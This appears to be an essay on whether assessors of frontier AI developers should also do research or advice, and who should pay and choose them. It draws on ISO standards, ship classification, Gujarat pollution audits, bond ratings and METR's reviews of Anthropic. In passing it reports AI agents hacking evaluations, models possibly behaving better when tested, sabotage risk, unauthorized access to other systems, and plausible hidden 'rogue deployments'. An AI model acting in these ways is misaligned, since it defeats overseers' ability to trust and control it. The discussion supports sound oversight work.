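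Whether help counts as consultancy therefore depends on how closely it is tailored to one client. If a developer rebuilt its safeguards because of a public lecture on filtering dangerous requests, the lecturer's employer could still certify that developer. A private memo recommending a particular filter would count as consultancy even if the developer ignored it. This distinction follows from the separatists' argument, though it can seem arbitrary. Someone who writes a memo for a client has a greater stake in that client's result than a lecturer has in any one listener's success.

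### Testing, inspection and the certification decision

Laboratories have more freedom. Clause 4.1 of ISO/IEC 17025 requires them to act impartially and to keep identifying risks to their impartiality, but it does not ban research or advice. Even a manufacturer's own laboratory can obtain accreditation. This freedom is acceptable because a test result is a narrow claim. If a laboratory reports that a model correctly answered 31 of 100 questions about pathogens, another laboratory with the same access can repeat the test to check the result.

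Inspection depends more on the judgement of the person doing it than laboratory testing does. The 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 defines inspection as combining measurement with professional judgement, according to CITA's *New ISO 17020 Standard Introduced* (2026), a notice from an association of vehicle inspection organizations. Much of what people call AI testing fits this description better than the laboratory one because it relies so heavily on the tester's judgement. Supporters of separation can fairly argue that the lenient rules for laboratories should not apply to it.

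All inspection bodies must be impartial, but the standard recognizes different degrees of independence. The new edition replaces types A, B and C with type A and type non-A, according to European Accreditation's *Publication of the new international standards*. Under clause A.1, a type A body must be independent of all the parties involved. According to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation body, neither the inspection body nor the legal entity it belongs to may design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or "similar competitive items". A type A body also may not have links, such as shared owners, directors, managers or contracts, to a separate company that does these things if the links could affect the outcome of an inspection.

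Clause A.1, applied literally to AI, would exclude many organizations. An evaluator that sells its own safety filter could not be a type A inspector of a developer's competing filter. An evaluator whose staff write code with a developer's model "uses" that model, and most evaluators probably use the leading models daily. Anyone adapting the standard to AI would have to decide whether ordinary use counts.

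Type non-A bodies may have such ties. Clause A.2 requires them to separate inspection from their other activities, and the same person may not both design and inspect an item unless the inspection scheme explicitly allows it and the results do not suffer. An organization can also be type A for some inspections and type non-A for others. The standards therefore do not support separating the roles in every case, but they do let anyone who relies on an inspection find out which type of body carried it out. California's law creates only one class of IVO, so a designation would not by itself show how independent an assessor was.

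The rules for certification are even stricter. Clause 4.2.6 of ISO/IEC 17065 bars a product certifier, and the legal entity it belongs to, from designing or making the products it certifies and from consulting for its clients. Clause 7.6.2 requires that the people who decide whether to grant a certificate must not have taken part in the evaluation. Clause 9.5.1 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 likewise separates the decision from the audit. A colleague who has only read the file has had no chance to grow close to the client's engineers, and can more easily notice weak evidence.

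*Management of impartiality*, guidance on certifying companies that package goods, similarly recommends that anyone who has advised or worked for a packer wait two years before deciding on its certification or resolving a complaint or appeal about it.

These standards suggest how AI evaluators could contribute without making the certification decision. A group that develops and runs tests could work as a laboratory and send its results to a certifier, which would interpret them. The certifier would need staff who could recognize a poor test, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the people who make certification decisions to have knowledge of AI. It is less clear whether enough such people would want to work for a certifier.

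### Four kinds of work under these rules

No accreditation standard yet covers judgments about how dangerous an advanced model is, so applying existing standards takes some guesswork. Suppose an evaluation group wants to certify a developer's AI management system, including the safeguards that the system is meant to control, after doing one of the following for that developer.

A group that publishes a benchmark, meaning a set of test questions and a scoring method, does not become a developer's consultant merely because the developer uses it to improve a model. Anyone can use the benchmark, so it is generic information, like a public lecture. A private version built to one developer's needs would be different. If a developer relies on the public benchmark to decide when a model is safe to release, an assessor who wrote it may be slow to see that it measures the wrong thing, and the consultancy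 rules do not address this problem.

Whether a group can certify a system after a paid red-team exercise that reports flaws depends on when and why it did the exercise. As part of the certification audit, attacking the safeguards is a way of gathering evidence. But a developer may also buy the exercise separately, a few months earlier, to check that its own controls work. That looks much like an internal audit, and ISO/IEC 42006 does not let a certifier avoid the ban by calling an internal audit an assessment. The group would then probably have to wait two years before certifying the system. A laboratory that only reported test results would not have to wait.

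Under ISO/IEC 42006, a group certifying a developer may report that the developer's filter misses dangerous requests when a user spreads them over several messages, but it may not recommend installing a particular classifier with a particular blocking threshold. It is less clear whether an auditor may say that the filter should consider whole conversations. A certifier could defend this as an opportunity for improvement, but a strict accreditation body might call it a solution. This difficulty is common in security work because an exact description of a weakness often reveals how to fix it.

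The laws and proposals for AI audits are more permissive on this point. Illinois requires audit reports to include any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance policies, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and California's AB 1405 also provides for suggested remedies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to recommend fixes for the problems they find. An auditor could probably satisfy both these and ISO/IEC 42006 by keeping its recommendations general, but general advice is less useful to a developer that has to fix something quickly.

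Helping to write a developer's safety policy is the clearest case of consultancy. The policy typically says who decides whether to release a model, what tests they need to see, and what happens if a test goes badly, so helping to write it means helping to establish a management system. Clause 5.2.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 would bar a group that offered this service to any developer from being an accredited certifier of management systems, even for developers it had never advised. An employee who had helped with the policy and then moved to an unrelated certifier would have to stay out of that developer's audit for two years.

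AB 1405 is both narrower and stricter than these standards. It bars an auditor from auditing work that it did for the company under audit, but lets the auditor advise other companies. The ban has no time limit, so an auditor could not avoid it by waiting two years. Someone who favors separation might want both a permanent ban on auditing one's own work and a general ban on selling advice about safeguards.

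### What *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends

Brundage and colleagues adopt much of the case for separation. They want audit firms to keep "strict boundaries" between assurance and other work, such as consulting, and they call for restrictions on non-audit services. They point to similar requirements in European aviation certification and American financial auditing, where the law bars auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. But they do not say outright that an auditor must never advise, and the boundaries they describe could separate departments within one firm.

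Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to avoid depending on any single client for a material share of their revenue. They acknowledge that the limits often used in other fields, 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, would be hard to meet in AI because so few companies build the most advanced models. An auditor with five equal clients would earn 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be needed, and note that a firm could stay below it more easily by also serving other AI companies or doing work other than audits. This is in tension with strict separation, since an auditor that gives up all its other work becomes more dependent on the developers it audits.

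Another difficulty is that many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies they would audit, and former employees of private companies often cannot sell theirs quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in a company they audit, but let other members of the team keep their shares if they disclosed them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts, they would also let someone who had recently left a developer work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, but not lead the audit. Auditors should justify any departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.

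The requirements also vary with the level of assurance. At the lowest of the four levels, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as the baseline for advanced AI, auditors need only make standard disclosures of conflicts and meet lighter independence requirements. The second level, which they propose as a near-term goal for the leading developers, adds cooling-off periods and more diverse sources of revenue. At the third, someone other than the developer must pay for the audit. Varying the requirements makes sense if readers understand that a low-level audit offers limited confidence. Otherwise, they may assume from the word "audit" that the assessor meets independence standards that apply only at higher levels.

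### What business groups asked for

Business groups that oppose audit requirements have also argued for strict rules on auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter opposing AB 1405 from the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. The groups wrote that it is perhaps less important for an auditor to be a third party than to be an independent professional who is bound by standards and holds a certificate of expertise.

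The letter calls for a framework with at least three features. It would expose auditors who commit misconduct or are negligent to reputational damage and legal consequences. It would ensure auditors' independence, impartiality and objectivity, and confirm their duty to keep business information confidential. It would also set clear standards by which companies, shareholders, the public and courts can evaluate and rely on audit reports.

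The passage does not say that auditors must give up research or advice, so it supports the separatists' aim more than their method. The groups also used it to argue against the bill. They said the field lacked the resources for complex audits, as well as standards and rules of conduct. An industry could use this argument to put off audits indefinitely, because a profession rarely develops before anyone has to hire its members. But the groups' account of the field was broadly accurate.

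### Too few experts and no settled standards

The main objection to separation is that the rules requiring it come from fields with settled standards and plenty of qualified assessors. A quality-management certifier, for example, works from a published standard that others wrote, so it can stay out of consulting without losing much expertise. Its clients can get advice elsewhere.

AI has neither advantage at present. Brundage and colleagues say that there are no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced AI. An assessor must often invent a test before running it, and inventing tests is research. The people best able to do this research are often the ones developers most want to consult. Suppose that four groups can competently test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and that a developer has paid three of them for help in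 the past two years. Strict separation would leave only one group to assess the developer, and that group might be busy or too expensive. The developer might then hire a firm that can check documents but doesn't know how to attack a model.

Standards will not settle soon either. The California Chamber of Commerce said in a later letter on SB 813, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that established standards organizations bring together thousands of experts over many years. The most advanced models change much faster. A strict ban might therefore protect readers from biased assessors but leave them with incompetent ones, who can miss a dangerous flaw just as easily.

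Supporters of separation can reply that unsettled standards make independence more important. An assessor with a detailed checklist has limited room to favour a client, because another assessor can go through the same list. Without a checklist, the assessor makes more judgements that a financial interest could influence, and outsiders have no agreed criteria for detecting favouritism. But this argument holds only if competent people remain available, so supporters of separation also need an answer to the shortage.

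Supporters of separation can partly answer this objection, because their rules exclude less than it suggests. The rules allow published research and public benchmarks. The people who devise tests can supply results to a separate certifier, or join an audit as subcontractors with a narrow task. An AI rule could also bar assessors only from advising the developers they assess, as clause 5.2.2.1 of ISO/IEC 42006 does, and drop the general ban in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Four expert groups could then advise some developers and assess others, but only if developers did not each hire all four as advisers.

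They can also point out that the standards organizations applied the ban on consultancy to the certification of AI management systems from the start. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British standards body's page on the standard, describes this as "a new certification market". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because certifiers of AI management systems could draw on a large existing profession that audits quality and information security, and most of their work is checking how a company is run. No comparable profession exists for finding out what an advanced model can do.

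The strongest case is for separating assessment from advice. A group that assesses developers can stop writing their safety policies and designing their filters without losing its ability to test models, and others can do that work. The case for separating it from research and red-teaming is weaker, because an assessor that gave them up might soon lack the knowledge to judge new models.

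## The case for one body doing both

It is difficult to strictly separate the study of AI risk from the assessment of developers, because there are too few experts and no settled standards. People who would let one body do both start from this difficulty, and they argue that an assessor who also does research will give better verdicts.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of whether a model behaves as they intend, but training may only have taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" developers' safety claims because the claims are too vague to verify. She thinks outside investigators should first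 produce more evidence by forming hypotheses about risk and finding ways to test them.

Other research groups describe the same problem. FAR.AI, a research organization, brought nearly 200 people from AI companies, universities, governments and safety groups to Seoul in July 2026. Its summary, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), lists several ways current measurements fall short. For example, evaluators run tests with a fraction of the computing power that models use in deployment, and models have overtaken the experts who grade some benchmarks.

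### Why the inventors of a test may be its best users

The people who invent tests this new are well placed to notice when those tests go wrong. In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved before. METR (2026) concluded that the tasks could not supply an upper limit and that it would have to develop harder ones. An assessor who had bought the same tasks ready-made might not have realized that the score no longer set a limit.

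A high score can also come from cheating. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, says that in some apparently successful attempts at long tasks, the AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated. To catch cheating, someone has to read what the agent did and know what an honest solution would look like. The problem is growing, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who report in METR's November update that the abilities most relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

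Few people can do this work. METR is one of the best-known evaluators, yet it lists only a few dozen staff. If the law made these people choose between inventing tests and certifying developers, many would probably choose inventing tests, because research drew them to the field. Certifiers would then have to recruit from those who were left.

Working closely with a developer also gives an assessor information it could not get otherwise. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a staff member. METR (2026) based its assessment mainly on this information and on what it knew of earlier models, and ran only a few tests itself, over ten business days. An assessor in this position must know which questions to ask and which answers sound wrong. In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access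 like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of a developer's systems and the developer's own.

Preparing for an outside reviewer can reveal mistakes. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its records for incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling material for METR, its staff noticed records the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. This is evidence for giving outsiders access to records, but weaker evidence for combining research and certification, because a certifier that did no research could have asked for the same records.

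A certifier that did no safety research could still check that a developer had run every test it promised in its safety policy, that the right person had signed the results, and that nobody had altered them. These checks are worth making, but a developer could pass all of them with tests that would not detect a dangerous model, and without research staff the certifier might never find out.

The argument is much less convincing for advice than for research. Someone who helped build a safeguard knows which shortcuts the engineers took, but an assessor with the right to question those engineers could learn most of this without gaining a stake in the result. Researchers have studied what accountants learn from advising their audit clients, but nobody has comparable evidence for AI. The argument also depends on the field staying immature. If standard tests emerge that any trained person can run,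 supporters of combining the roles will lose their best reason.

### METR's earlier division of labour

After METR tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, some people took it for an auditor. METR replied publicly that its work should not be considered an audit of either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to tell outsiders what it found. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

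METR said its top priority was the science of evaluation, and that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed at it. It wanted to build procedures that people in governments, developers or other outside bodies could apply. It did not rule out doing evaluations itself. That would depend on whether governments required them, how well others performed them, and whether METR could hire the staff without neglecting its research.

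Under this division of labour, researchers design and publish the tests, and a separate assessor runs them and gives the verdict. The assessor can readily drop a bad test because it has no reputation invested in it. The researchers can collaborate with developers as closely as they like, because nobody relies on them for a verdict. Part of this already happens. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

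Dividing research and certification between two organizations is difficult because tests go out of date quickly. METR is known for measuring AI by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November 2025, says that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less and that the leading models could already complete many of them. A certifier that had built its procedures around those tasks would have needed replacements almost at once. The division could still work if the researchers had a lasting duty to supply new tests and warn certifiers when old ones no longer worked. A contract or a public grant could create that duty, but the researchers would then be doing a good part of the certifier's thinking.

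METR has since moved beyond designing tests for others and now assesses developers itself. It published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, and that autumn it began a programme to assess the risk from whole companies as well as single models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR had access to the most capable models that each used internally. The report concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

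That report is close to assurance, because it gives outsiders a conclusion about named companies that rests partly on evidence they cannot see. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, also includes written testimony to the US Senate on incidents involving AI agents, and an announcement of about $71 million in new funding commitments. Over the same period, METR continued to help developers write their safety policies, and its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. METR says on its website that it earlier prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards to their models' measured abilities, and that many developers have adopted policies built on the idea. METR issues no certificates, but it now does nearly all the other work that advocates of separation would divide among several bodies.

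### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best test so far of combining safety research and certification is METR's reviews of reports in which Anthropic argues that its models carry little risk of catastrophe. METR had worked with Anthropic and received access from it, but it repeatedly said in these public reviews that Anthropic's reasoning was poor.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, so it provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing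 answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

Any careful auditor could have found the miscounted answer. The more serious criticism drew on METR's earlier research, which had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A certifier that did no research might have only confirmed that the survey took place and corrected the count. This is a small example of research improving an assessment.

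In a review published in March, METR (2026) examined the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, meaning harmful actions that a model takes against its developer's wishes. METR agreed that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe in this way was "very low but not negligible". But it found several supporting claims weak, and it worried that the model might behave better when it recognized it was being tested. METR said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

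The autumn reviews were at least as critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI, said the review questioned the method but affirmed that risk is low.

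In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of July 15 had been low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer has more reason to resent that finding than a complaint about a survey, because a warning threshold is meant to show when more caution is due.

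### What the reviews leave open

METR published these reviews on terms that gave Anthropic considerable control. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say their conclusions did not change after Anthropic saw the draft. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal risk report. For the summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR wrote a first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result.

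By November METR had much deeper access, but its readers saw less of the evidence. Alongside the review, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and withholding the information may even be good for safety. But readers still have to rely on METR's judgement, including its reading of evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell the competent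 and tough ones from the friendly ones, which is difficult with redactions on this scale.

In each review, METR criticized Anthropic's arguments but accepted that the overall risk was low. This limits what the reviews can show about METR's independence, because if the risk really was low, an entirely independent assessor and a compromised one would both have said so.

The criticism is better evidence, though it is easy to overrate. Suppose an independent assessor would publish a review as critical as the one in May nine times out of ten, and an assessor anxious to keep its access would do so five times out of ten. With these invented numbers, a reader who began with even odds on METR's independence should raise the probability to about 64% after one such review. Further reviews by the same people of the same company add less evidence than the first, because whatever allowed METR to be candid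 in May probably still applied in October.

In these reviews, METR never had to say that the risk was too high while the developer had a profitable release ready, which would be a harder test. The reviews also don't show how other developers would behave, since Anthropic had chosen to invite criticism, or how an assessor that depended on developers' fees would behave, since METR takes no money from AI companies.

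Some critics think METR is already too close to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

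The complaint about authority is sound, but it applies equally to a body that only certifies. Any assessor can lose access until a law gives assessors a right to it. The complaint about social ties weakens the case for combining roles more, because close collaboration tends to produce such ties and the argument from competence is an argument for close collaboration.

### Ship classification societies

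Shipping has combined these roles for much longer. A classification society surveys ships and certifies that they meet its own technical rules. Smeele and Stevens write in *Classification societies and the public interest* that the societies began in the 18th century as private businesses that surveyed ships for insurers, who wanted reliable information about them. Lloyd's Register became a separate society in 1834 and published rules for building and surveying ships the same year. Norwegian insurers' common rules for ship construction led to the founding of DNV in 1864. Shipowners now pay the societies for certification.

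Lloyd's Register, DNV and their competitors do research, advise the industry, write rules for ships and certify ships against them. The reasons for combining these roles resemble those in AI. Surveyors see where hulls crack and corrode, their engineers study why, and the next edition of the rules can require thicker steel or more frequent inspection. After the tanker Erika sank, for instance, the French certifier Bureau Veritas called for tighter structural checks in the surveys held between the main ones. A certifier that only applied other people's rules would have had less reason to notice the gap in those checks.

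Classification societies offer a wide range of advice. *Classification societies*, a page describing several societies' services, includes one that helps ship operators obtain certification for environmental management and prepare for rules on ballast water. RINA, an Italian society that acts for 122 national ship registries, offers other services alongside certification. A certifier of management systems that helped clients set up such a system would break the ban on consultancy in ISO/IEC 17021-1. Shipping sets different limits on combining advice with certification, and the societies themselves disagree about what those limits should be.

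Christopher Wiernicki, as chief executive of the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), objected when rival societies began promoting their own energy-saving ship designs. According to ABS, he thought this created a fundamental conflict with their role as independent providers of safety approval. A society that designs a hull and then approves it is judging its own work. Wiernicki had an interest in criticizing competitors, but his objection is still informative because his own society both wrote rules and certified ships, and he thought design went too far. The equivalent in AI would be an evaluator that designs a safeguard and then assesses it, whereas writing a public test is closer to writing the rules.

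### How governments and rivals control the societies

Several outside parties can check a society's work. Governments authorize societies to carry out legally required inspections for them and can withdraw that authority. Under European Union Regulation 391/2009, shipowners and shipbuilders may not control a society that does this work for member states, and no single company may supply a substantial part of its revenue. The European Commission reassesses each recognized society at least every two years, and can fine it or end its recognition. Port inspectors board foreign ships, detain unsafe ones, and publish records showing which societies certified them.

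The societies also restrain one another through the International Association of Classification Societies. Without its rules, shipowners could escape a strict society by moving to a lenient one, a practice known as class-hopping. The rules require the new society to find out which surveys and repairs the old one demanded, and the owner must deal with any that are overdue.

Few of the checks on ship classification societies exist for AI assessors. California's agency will be able to suspend a designation, much as a government can withdraw a society's authority. But AI has no equivalent of the port inspector, who examines ships independently of the society and may find defects it missed. Without such checks, a lenient AI assessor could keep a good record for years.

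### The Erika and the Prestige

Two oil spills showed how ship classification could fail. The tanker Erika sank off France in December 1999 while classed by RINA, and the Prestige, which ABS had classed, sank off Spain in November 2002. Both ships held certificates from established societies with long technical experience, so competence did not guarantee that a certificate was sound.

After the Erika sank, *Others sink in Erika's wake*, an article in the trade publication Liability Risk and Insurance, reported that four different societies had classed the ship at different times. It said that many shipping companies acted on safety only when a society threatened to withhold class, and that they could change societies too easily. A society's main power over an owner is the threat to withdraw its certificate, and that threat is weaker if a rival will issue another. The ship's history suggests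 that the danger is competition for fees, though it does not prove that any of the four societies was lenient, since owners also switch for price or convenience. It gives no sign that research or rule-writing corrupted the surveys.

Courts then had to decide whether a classification society owed anything to people who had never hired it. The first rulings came in January 2008 and reached opposite results. ITIC's *Challenges Facing Classification Societies* explains that a Paris court held RINA partly responsible for the loss of the Erika, along with the cargo owner, the shipowner and the ship's manager. A US court dismissed Spain's claim against ABS over the Prestige, accepting that an international convention on oil pollution covered classification societies as providers of services to the ship. When the appeals ended in 2012, RINA was still liable and ABS was not.

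Unlike its fees, the threat of such claims gives a society a reason to be strict. Harrison (2003), writing in *Specter of Class Liability* as the legal director of Lloyd's Register, named liability as one of the main issues facing the societies after the Prestige. *Classification Societies and Limitation of Liability*, a law review article, points out that international conventions and American law cap the liability of nearly everyone else in a shipping venture, but do not specifically protect the societies, which inspect a ship only from time to time.

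An AI assessor would face the same problem with far fewer resources. One large judgment could bankrupt a small research nonprofit, and fear of one might lead its best people to leave certification to accounting firms that have better insurance but know less about AI. If the law gave assessors complete immunity, they would lose a strong reason to be careful. Capping the damages they could owe, except when they had been reckless, would preserve some of that incentive without driving the experts out.

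## The case for changing who pays and who chooses the assessor

Each of the four societies that classed the Erika worked for a client who could leave for a rival. Supporters of the third view think a client's power to hire, pay and drop its assessor does more damage than mixing research with assessment. Even an assessor that does no research and gives no advice needs the developer to hire it again next year. If someone other than the developer assigned and paid for the work, an assessor would have much less to fear from giving an unwelcome verdict, even if it also did a great deal of research.

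Who chooses the assessor probably matters more than who pays. If a regulator picks the assessor and sets the fee, the developer gains little leverage by paying it. But if an industry fund pays and the developer picks from a list, every assessor on the list still benefits from a reputation for leniency. California's SB 813 leaves both choice and payment to the developer, though it bars fees that depend on the result.

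The best evidence on what happens when these powers change hands comes from pollution audits in India and bond ratings in the United States.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to have a yearly audit by a private firm. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants, and reported to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certification for a false report.

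These safeguards did not work. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories often paid less for an audit than the required measurements cost. They paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

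Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
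- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

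Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the colleges found 19%. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

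The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from attracting firms that were more honest.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, while the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator used its powers. It seldom threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it did so more than 70% of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed a factory's behaviour only where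 the regulator was likely to act on them. An honest assessment of an AI developer may likewise change little if nobody has the power or the will to respond.

### Four changes at once

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show what random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. They also doubt that some of the changes would work separately. Auditors could accept higher pay without improving their work if nobody checked it. With repeat readings but no random assignment, an auditor who wanted to be rehired would still profit from a reputation for leniency. If randomly assigned auditors were paid too little, they could not afford to take the measurements.

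There is weaker evidence about two of the parts, accuracy pay and the colleges' checks. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Under the old system, firms reported more accurately after the colleges had recently visited one of their plants. Neither comparison was randomized, but both suggest that some of the improvement came from checking and rewarding accuracy, not only from cutting auditors' tie to the factory. A government that only moved AI assessors' fees into a pool could not expect the Gujarat result.

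The Gujarat experiment favours the third view over strict separation in one respect. Auditors there also had to recommend ways for the plant to control its pollution, and their reports became far more accurate even though they kept that duty. However, making a few recommendations in an audit report gives an auditor a much smaller stake than designing a plant's treatment system for a fee, which the experiment did not test.

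The regulator later adopted the idea. According to 3ie (2019), an organization that funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator's leaders approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and put the changes into effect in January 2015. So a real agency could at least administer such a scheme, though this doesn't show that the gains lasted. Duflo and colleagues measured only two years of results, and warned that the people doing the rechecks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

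The scheme was easier to run in Gujarat than it would be for AI. The colleges could sample the same pipe with the same equipment and compare the result with the legal limit. A second team could rerun an AI assessor's tests and catch invented or careless results, but two honest teams might still disagree about whether a model was hiding its abilities. Gujarat also had more volunteer auditors than the researchers needed, and 42 firms worked in the sample in the first year. Only a handful of groups can do the equivalent work for AI.

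The size of the effect will not carry over to AI either. Auditors in Gujarat were fabricating data on a large scale, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do anything similar. If the problem in AI is that honest evaluators stop testing a day early, better incentives will produce a smaller improvement that is harder to detect.

### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Bond ratings are a closer test case for AI assessment because a rating is a judgement rather than a measurement. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay, and a better grade usually lowers the interest the borrower pays. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

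Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used that gap in timing. They took corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and compared S&P's rating of each bond with Moody's. Changes in companies' finances or the wider economy could also have altered S&P's ratings after 1974, but they should have affected Moody's ratings too. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them in 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

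Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on the bonds by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P had more reason to please issuers when it expected a larger fee or when their credit was weaker and they had more to gain from a good rating, and it raised its ratings only for those issuers' bonds. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously produce that pattern.

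Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same period and reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default than agencies paid by investors, and that their more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. A company that hires an agency may show it confidential information, some of which will be good news. On this reading, S&P's grades rose partly because S&P had learned more.

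Better information and favouritism may both explain the higher ratings. Better information alone hardly explains why they are concentrated among companies that pay large fees. It more easily explains their concentration among weaker borrowers, since a company that looks risky from outside has the most to gain by opening its books to an agency. Better prediction of default doesn't rule out favouritism either, because an agency could learn enough to rank companies more accurately while still rating all its best customers slightly too high.

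For AI, the 2014 paper raises a concern about access. Developers let assessors see unreleased models and internal records partly because the two have a working relationship, and a reform that broke that relationship could leave assessors independent but poorly informed. The law can avoid this trade-off by giving assessors a right to the information regardless of who pays them. Rating agencies in the 1970s had to win issuers' cooperation, whereas Illinois will require large developers to give their auditors access to the relevant materials.

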